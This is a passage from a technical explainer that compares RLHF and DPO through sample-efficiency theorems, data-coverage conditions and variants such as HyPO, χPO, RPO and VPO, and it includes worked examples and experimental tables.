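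*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* constructs a task for this purpose. A response consists of two tokens, s and t, and each token has a vector ψ of d features. The reward is

r(s, t) = β w·ψ(s) + β ψ₁(s, t)

Only k of the d weights in w are non-zero, with k much smaller than d. The second term is the first feature of the pair, which the construction sets to

ψ₁(s, t) = ψ₁(t) + v·ψ(s)

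where v is a vector with many non-zero entries. The reward model receives the features of the pair as inputs, so it only needs to find the few non-zero weights in w.

The policy must choose s before t. Under the reference policy, the distribution of t does not depend on s, so the logarithm of the average of exp ψ₁(s, t) over t is v·ψ(s) plus a constant. The optimal weights for the first token are therefore w + v, which is no longer sparse. The paper calls this the "curse of value function" because the policy has to learn the reward together with the value of what may follow, and adding that value can remove the reward's simple structure.

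To isolate this effect, the proof gives both models the correct weights for the second token and uses only comparisons between repeated tokens, such as ss against s′s′. Every predicted reward gap then depends only on the first token's features, through w for the reward model and w + v for DPO. Known results on estimating sparse and dense vectors give the rates in the table. The error is the average squared error in the reward gaps on the dataset. The last column uses d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 10 million, and sets constants to 1.

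| Method | Rate | Kind of bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with at most k non-zero weights | O(k log d / n) | Upper | 0.000007 |
| Reward model with a penalty on absolute weights | O(√(k log d / n)) | Upper | 0.0026 |
| DPO by maximum likelihood | O(d/n) | Upper | 0.0001 |
| Any estimator for DPO's weights | Ω(d/n) | Lower | 0.0001 |

(The upper bounds hold with probability 1 − δ and contain a further log(1/δ), which the table omits.)

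The first and last rows prove a gap, but the estimator in the first row must search over sets of k features, which quickly becomes impractical. The penalty in the second row is easy to compute, but its guarantee is weaker than DPO's whenever the lower bound applies, because that bound requires n to be at least of order d², ignoring logarithms. The penalty may work better than its guarantee, but the theorem does not prove this. An ordinary reward model, fitted by maximum likelihood with no preference for sparse weights, would have no advantage here.

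The result is narrower for policy quality than for reward error. When the reward model has at most k non-zero weights, RLHF's loss on J is at most of order √(dk log d / n), while DPO's is at least of order d²/n. With the same numbers, these bounds are 0.083 and 0.1. DPO's lower bound applies only from about 7 million comparisons, and it falls faster than RLHF's upper bound as n grows, so the bounds separate the methods only up to about 14 million. More features or a sparser reward would widen this range, and the missing constants could widen or close it.

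The lower bound also applies to "any estimator" only if w + v is treated as an unknown vector of d numbers, but v is part of the feature map, which DPO also has. An estimator that subtracted v from the policy's weights and looked for a sparse remainder would match the reward model's rate. To find v, it would have to average over the reference policy's possible continuations, which is part of solving the inner problem. So the comparisons contain enough information for either method, and DPO needs more of them because it doesn't do this calculation.

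The size of the saving in practice is unclear. The paper cites work on a pre-trained reward model with frozen features, where between 4.2 and 7.5 per cent of the weights were enough. If such a model had 4,096 features, the ratio of d to k log d would be between 1.6 and 2.9, a modest saving. The theorem covers two-token responses and does not extend directly to longer ones, although they mix reward and value in the same way.

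*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) recommends an explicit reward model when sample efficiency matters most, and DPO when the policy can adequately represent the preference structure. These recommendations conflict in the two-token task, where the policy class contains the optimum but DPO still needs more comparisons than an explicit reward model does.

The researchers who proved the two-token theorem also tested the general idea on GPT-2 Large, without imposing sparsity. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward by a wider margin. This supports the claim about learning rewards from few labels, but they did not train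 a policy on the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain.

### Why matching classes may not be equally easy to learn

In practice, reward models are often as large as the policies they train, so a difference in size does not explain why RLHF would need fewer labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proposes that judging a finished response is easier than writing one, and that training needs less data to find a simple function, even when the model can also represent complex ones. Neural networks appear to learn this way, though researchers disagree about why. This tendency would play the same role as the explicit limit on non-zero weights in the two-token task.

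On this view, fitting the reward model produces a fairly simple reward function, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for it. The paper proves that if the reward model is restricted to a set of simple rewards, RLHF returns the same policy as maximum likelihood over the policies that are optimal for those rewards. This requires reinforcement learning to reach the inner optimum for the fitted reward, so the policy class must contain that optimum. DPO searches the whole policy class because there is no easy way to test whether a policy is optimal for some simple reward.

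A one-to-one correspondence between rewards and policies doesn't remove this difference, because finding the policy for a given reward still requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem. A policy that fits the comparisons must already include the solution to that problem.

### Tests on summarisation

The experiments in the same paper use Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarise online posts. Offline DPO and the reward model start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and train on the same human comparisons. In the two-stage method, a policy generates 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranks them, and another round of DPO trains on the best and worst. Both methods use DPO as the optimiser, which removes the usual difference between DPO and PPO from the comparison. GPT-4o judges the results.

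The two-stage method performed clearly better, even with the same number of gradient steps. Without any new human labels, it also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO. The paper then tests several explanations for the gap.

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The two-stage method stays closer to the reference | Use the same regulariser for both | The gap remains |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Generate summaries for almost three times as much data | Almost no further gain |
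| A reward model makes better use of varied data | Train only on summaries from the fine-tuned model, labelled by GPT-4o | The reward model still improves the offline DPO policy |

These tests make each explanation less likely to account for the whole gap, but each could still contribute to it. The second test, for example, starts after the policy has already trained on many generated summaries, and the first few could still have helped.

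Another explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They did in the experiments, but they were also better on familiar text. On held-out comparisons similar to the training data, an ordinary reward model was more accurate than one built from a policy's token probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward was less accurate still. The order was the same when each model was used to pick the best of many new summaries. The reward model's advantage on unfamiliar text therefore still needs an explanation.

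The paper's own explanation implies that a small reward model should be enough for summarisation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. It also implies that the two-stage method should lose its advantage when writing is no harder than judging. To test this, the researchers changed the task in two ways:

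- They limited summaries to two words, which leaves very little to plan. The two-stage method then improved the win rate by only about 1 per cent.
- They replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A model that could predict this score well would need to know the reference summary, and could then simply write it. The two-stage method gave no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

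Both results fit the explanation, but each change affects more than the relative difficulty of judging and writing. Two-word summaries may differ too little for any method to gain much. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to predict overlap with a text it is not given, so it may be inaccurate. An inaccurate reward model would not improve the policy under most other explanations either.

Another experiment varied the number of human comparisons, and the two-stage method's lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points throughout. If the method's benefit is that it needs fewer labels, the lead should eventually disappear as labels accumulate, and the paper acknowledges that its explanation predicts this with unlimited data. As reasons the lead persisted, it suggests that summarisation needs far more comparisons than the dataset contains, and that the reward model may become more complex as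 data are added while remaining simpler than the policy.

A limited policy class could also produce a lead that doesn't shrink. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* accepts that simpler rewards can save labels, but cites some of these summarisation results as evidence that the policy class was too small. A shared architecture doesn't rule this out, because a score for a complete summary and a sum of token log-probabilities may not cover the same set of functions. More comparisons would help distinguish the two explanations, since they should reduce a shortage of labels but not a shortage of capacity.

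## The cost when the comparisons miss what the policy produces

RLHF applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy generates, because J averages the penalty over the policy's own responses. DPO's loss depends only on log ratios for responses that people have labelled. Probability can therefore move from those responses to one outside the dataset without changing the loss, provided the probability of each labelled response falls by the same proportion.

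### What the loss leaves open

In the three-response example, suppose people compare only a with b. With unlimited labels, a uniform reference and β = 1, DPO's loss is smallest when a is 4/3 times as likely as b. The probability of c can be anything below 1.

| Probability of c | Probabilities of a, b | DPO loss | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571, 0.429 | 0.683 | 1.263 | 0.847 |
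| 0.125 | 0.500, 0.375 | 0.683 | 1.105 | 0.981 |
| 0.5 | 0.286, 0.214 | 0.683 | 0.632 | 0.567 |
| 0.9 | 0.057, 0.043 | 0.683 | 0.126 | −0.579 |

Which of these policies training finds depends on where it starts and how the model generalises. If each response has its own parameter and training starts at the reference, c keeps almost all its probability and ends at 33.1 per cent. In a language model, responses share parameters, so training on a and b could raise or lower c's probability.

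A reward model fitted to the same pairs also leaves the reward of c undetermined, and every policy in the table that sometimes returns c is the inner optimum for some value of that reward. But RLHF has two limits that DPO lacks. If the reference never returns c, the penalty for returning it is infinite, so the inner optimum never returns it either. Developers also usually clip or normalise learned rewards, which limits how high the reward of c can be. If rewards must lie between 0 and ln 4, no reward function that fits the labels can make the inner optimum return c more than 63 per cent of the time at β = 1.

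### Global, local and single-policy coverage

Suppose that both responses in every pair come from the reference. The ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) then measures how much more often a policy gives a response than the data collection did. Theorists use this ratio to define three conditions:

- Global coverage holds with constant C if the ratio is at most C for every policy, prompt and response.
- Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.
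- Single-policy coverage concerns one policy that the developer would like to match. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it by the policy's own average of the ratio, C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

For example, suppose the reference policy returns c one time in a thousand and otherwise returns a and b equally often. A policy that always returns a has C(π) of about 2, and one that always returns c has C(π) = 1,000, which is also the global constant.

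These numbers determine how far an accurate reward model can be trusted away from its data. Let e(y) be the error in the learned reward, after removing any constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[|e(y)|] = E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y)) |e(y)|] ≤ √(C(π) E_ref[e(y)²])

If the average squared error on reference responses is 0.0001, the average error is at most 0.014 for the policy that always returns a and at most 0.32 for the policy that always returns c.

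Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences, a bounded true reward, and a learned or implicit reward whose average squared error on the reference's responses is at most ε. The shortfall in J is then of order C√ε for both methods, where C is the global coverage constant for DPO and the local one for RLHF.

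The RLHF result also requires learned rewards to lie between −R and R. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so if an RLHF policy scores higher than the reference, its penalty is no larger than its gain in learned reward. That gain is at most 2R, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, and coverage matters only within that distance.

To show that DPO needs more, Song and colleagues use three responses, one of which the reference never produces. In the running example, if the reference returns a and b half the time each and never returns c, the inner optimum is (4/7, 3/7, 0). If DPO's implicit rewards, including the normalising constant, are too low by 0.1 for both a and b, their average squared error is only 0.01. But the probabilities of a and b are each multiplied by exp(−0.1/β), and the rest goes to c, which gets 9.5 per cent at β = 1 and 63 per cent at β =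 0.1. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases, so J is minus infinity. Song and colleagues also give a similar counterexample for IPO.

This extreme failure requires the reference model to give a response a probability of exactly zero. A language model gives every response a positive probability, so global coverage always holds with some finite constant C. But C is too large to give a useful guarantee. There are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most 10^−470, and C is at least 10^470.

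The local constant can also be very large. If R = 1 and β = 0.1, RLHF can multiply a response's probability by as much as e^20, or about 485 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence still allows exponentially large ratios, and they conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty.

### When unseen responses share features with seen ones

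These definitions treat each response as unrelated to the others. If responses share features, comparisons of some can reveal the rewards of others. In an example from Song and colleagues, the rewards are linear and the features of y₂ lie exactly halfway between those of y₁ and y₃. The reward gap between y₂ and y₃ must then equal the gap between y₁ and y₂, so comparing y₁ with y₂ is enough to find all three rewards. If y₂ beats y₁, training should favour y₃, which nobody has seen. (The reward weights in the printed example are the wrong way round for this conclusion.)

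They also simulate 100 responses with 16 features each, using comparisons of only the first 50. The best response was not among those 50, but both DPO and reinforcement learning made it more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In a second simulation, the responses shared no features, and DPO raised the average probability of the unseen ones regardless of their quality.

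Developers often see DPO lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. That probability may be shifting to better responses, or to text that nobody has judged. Huang and colleagues give an example of the second case, in which a restricted reward class leads the policy to favour a bad response that never appears in the data.

### Restoring the penalty without new labels

The method that Song and colleagues propose, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), restores one part of the inner problem. It minimises

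L_DPO(π) + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ sets the weight of the added penalty. The first term uses the labelled pairs, and the second uses responses sampled from the current policy during training. Nobody has to label these responses, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities that the two models assign to them.

When the comparisons cover only a and b, a very small λ is enough for HyPO to choose among the policies in the first table. With a uniform reference, it picks the policy closest to the reference, which returns c 33.6 per cent of the time. It cannot find the optimal 12.5 per cent, because nothing in the data indicates that c is bad. If the reference never returns c, HyPO's policy doesn't either.

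Song and colleagues prove that a version with a hard limit on the KL divergence needs only local coverage, as RLHF does. They test the penalised version by training Pythia models to summarise online posts, using GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
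| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO and won more often, but its win rate was still below PPO's. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not explain all of RLHF's advantage. They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. However, HyPO also had a length penalty in those runs, so the KL term may not explain the whole difference. HyPO took 18 hours to train, compared with 3 for DPO, because it had to generate text during training.

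### A penalty that grows with poor coverage

RLHF and HyPO both rely on the KL divergence, which can stay small even when a policy returns a response far more often than the reference does. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence rises much faster with that ratio. In the definition that Huang and colleagues use,

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²]

which equals (C(π) − 1)/2. Penalising it is therefore the same as penalising poor coverage.

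Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), targets the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. The KL part keeps every probability positive, so DPO's substitution still works. The implicit reward becomes

r_π(x, y) = β [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) + log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

The only other change to DPO's loss is clipping large differences in implicit reward. Training still uses a fixed dataset and needs no reward model, sampling or inner loop.

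The earlier reference produces c once in a thousand times, so a dataset of 300 pairs from it would contain no c more than half the time. In this example, the fitted reward has the right gap between a and b but wrongly puts c one unit above a. The table compares the best policies for this fitted reward under each penalty. The expected rewards use the true rewards, under which the reference scores 1.241.

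| β | Probability of c, KL only (%) | Probability of c, χ² and KL (%) | Expected reward, KL only | Expected reward, χ² and KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.259 | 1.251 |
| 0.1 | 97.7 | 1.0 | 0.032 | 1.324 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9 | 9.8 | 0.000 | 1.251 |

At β = 0.1, a mistake about one rare response ruins the policy under the KL penalty but does little harm under the χ² penalty. RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO here, because both return the KL-only policy for this reward. Keeping the inner problem therefore doesn't help unless its penalty is strong enough. However, with the stronger penalty, χPO would return c only 1 per cent of the time even if c really were the best response.

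The guarantee for χPO follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Let s² be the average squared error in reward gaps on pairs from the reference, π* any policy the developer wants to match, and π̂ the policy that χPO returns. Ignoring constants, the shortfall in expected reward is at most

s√C(π*) + βC(π*) + [s√C(π̂) − βC(π̂)]

The bracket is the possible overestimate of the learned policy's reward minus the penalty on that policy. It is at most s²/(4β), however poorly the data cover π̂. Choosing β = s/√C(π*) makes the whole bound proportional to s√C(π*), so only the coverage of π* matters.

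The full theorem gives a shortfall of order √(C(π*)/n) for n comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. It assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs drawn from the reference, bounded implicit reward gaps, and a policy class that contains the optimum for the combined penalty. The best β depends on C(π*), which a developer doesn't know. A single β that works for every π* gives the weaker rate C(π*)/√n. Huang and colleagues also prove that, if preferences need not follow any reward function, no algorithm can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

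"Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization" gives an example in which DPO does much worse than χPO. The reference policy returns a mediocre response half the time. Two rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and the reward class allows either assignment. With n comparisons, there is at least a 6 per cent chance that neither rare response appears. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and DPO may choose the wrong one. If it does and β is below 1/(2 log n), DPO puts too much probability on the bad response. In a version with a second prompt, a larger β leaves DPO with a shortfall of order 1/log n, whereas χPO's is of order 1/√n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves DPO's rate and divides χPO's by about 32.

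In the experiments, a Pythia model with a billion parameters summarised online posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At their best settings, the two methods perform within the margin of error of each other. χPO tolerates a small β and long training far better. Some of that is expected, because the same β gives χPO a stronger penalty. The result is still useful to a developer who can't search for the right settings.

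### Putting the inner value into the outer loss

Another way to deal with unseen responses is to change how the reward function is chosen. When several reward functions fit the labels equally well, the outer loss can favour those whose inner problem allows a lower best score, or those that allow a higher one. This best score is J(π_r, r) = β log Z(x).

Adding a constant to every reward also raises this score, and subtracting the expected reward of a fixed baseline policy π_base removes that effect. For a single prompt, DPO's substitution writes r(y) as β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Averaging this over responses from the baseline and rearranging gives

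J(π_r, r) − E_base[r(y)] = −β E_base[log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y))]

With the true rewards, a uniform reference and β = 1, the best inner score is 0.981. If the baseline always returns a, the left-hand side is 0.981 − 1.386 = −0.405. The log ratio for a is ln(3/2), so the right-hand side is also −0.405.

The new outer problem is to minimise

L(r) + η (J(π_r, r) − E_base[r(y)])

where η can have either sign. This problem no longer splits into reward fitting followed by policy training, because its objective depends on the inner optimum even when the dataset is fixed. But DPO's substitution still reduces it to a single loss. Up to a constant, that loss is

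L_DPO(π) − ηβ E_base[log π(y)]

DPO is the case η = 0. A positive η adds a supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate the baseline's responses, and a negative η pushes the policy away from them.

When η is positive, this is also the objective of AIHF, which Li and colleagues use to combine comparisons with demonstrations. Their weight w corresponds to ηβ, and their demonstrations to the baseline's responses. The same supervised loss can therefore represent either extra evidence about what people want or caution about what the comparisons don't determine.

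### Caution with a fixed dataset

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) use a positive η and call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). In their experiments, the baseline responses are the preferred responses in the dataset. When people compare only *a* with *b*, the preferred response is *a* four sevenths of the time and *b* three sevenths. With a uniform reference and β = 1, RPO then returns the policy (4/7, 3/7, 0) for any positive η, so the supervised loss reduces the probability of the third response, which nobody compared, to zero.

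RPO's result depends on the baseline. With the uniform reference as the baseline and a very small η, RPO would return response c a third of the time. The supervised loss can also conflict with the comparisons. At β = 0.1, DPO makes response a about 18 times as likely as b, whereas imitating the preferred responses keeps the ratio at 4/3. The value of η determines where RPO settles between these two ratios.

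Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a closely related problem, in which the policy must do well against the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels reasonably well:

maximise over π: min over r of [L(r) + η (J(π, r) − E_base[r(y)])]

If the reward class contains the true reward and all rewards lie between 0 and R, the shortfall in expected reward is at most of order 1/√N for N comparisons. The bound depends on how well the data cover the policy to be matched and the baseline, but does not require coverage of every policy. Like the bound for χPO, it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. At R = 5 that factor is about 22,000 in both bounds, so the theorems are more useful for understanding how error scales than for estimating how many labels a developer needs.

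The practical loss reverses the order by first picking the reward function with the lowest total and then returning the best policy for that function. The two orders give the same policy if the reward class is compact and the objective satisfies a form of convexity in the reward. Linear rewards can satisfy this, but neural networks generally don't.

The example with two rare responses shows why the order matters. If neither appears in the data, the two reward functions fit equally well and have the same best inner score. Minimising the practical loss must select one of them, and the resulting policy may favour the wrong response. A convex class would also contain the average of the two functions, which gives both rare responses a middling reward. This average has a lower best inner score, so minimising the practical loss would select it, and the resulting policy would mostly return the safe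 response. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, DPO with a supervised loss has no guarantee based on single-policy coverage, even in a case where the original max–min problem succeeds.

Liu and colleagues followed the training set-ups of two Zephyr chat models and report that RPO beat DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. The result supports adding the supervised loss, but the theorem doesn't fully explain the gain, because the models are not convex classes.

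### Exploration when people can label more responses

If a cautious policy never returns c, people can't find out whether c is the best response. If people can label new pairs during training, it may be better to assume that uncertain responses are good and test them.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for both purposes. Its method, VPO, makes η positive for a fixed dataset and negative when the policy can generate new pairs for labelling. VPO requires the average reward under a fixed "calibration policy" to be zero, which has the same effect as subtracting a baseline's reward.

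Suppose again that the first round of comparisons covers only a and b, and the calibration policy returns only those two. A negative η moves probability towards c. The next round of pairs then includes c, people prefer a to c four times out of five, and the comparison loss lowers c's probability. The rewards need an upper limit, or the program could raise c's reward without bound before anyone had labelled it. This exploration differs from that of the sampling-distribution term, which favours pairs whose labels are easy to predict.

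Cen and colleagues prove guarantees for both settings when rewards are linear, and their rates match those for standard reinforcement learning. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) also adds an optimistic term to DPO, and claims to give the first practical online RLHF algorithm that provably explores efficiently with general function classes. Its theory covers tasks where each action has a known result, as in text generation, where each action adds a token. The paper leaves open whether easier problems need fewer samples.

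Huang and colleagues find it surprising that the optimistic method needs no convexity when the cautious one does. One reason for the difference is that with a negative η, the reward function and the policy are both chosen to raise the same inner score, so both choices minimise the same total and can be made in either order. With a positive η, one choice raises the score and the other lowers it, so the order can change the answer.

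### How much coverage explains

Earlier experiments had shown that online training tends to do better than offline training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind confirmed the advantage and tested possible causes. They concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap on its own, and that sampling from the current policy plays a central role.

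They also found that offline training made policies better at telling which of two responses people prefer but worse at writing responses. In the first table in this section, all four policies predict the comparison of a with b equally well, but their expected rewards range from 0.126 to 1.263. Accuracy on labelled pairs doesn't measure how often a policy writes a response that none of the pairs contain.

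Poor coverage isn't necessarily the main cause. In the 2025 summarisation experiments from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the separate reward model also did better on familiar text, where coverage should matter least. HyPO restores the penalty on generated text but still falls short of PPO, which suggests other causes may contribute. Unlike HyPO, PPO uses a learned reward to score that text, so the reward model may explain some of the remaining gap.
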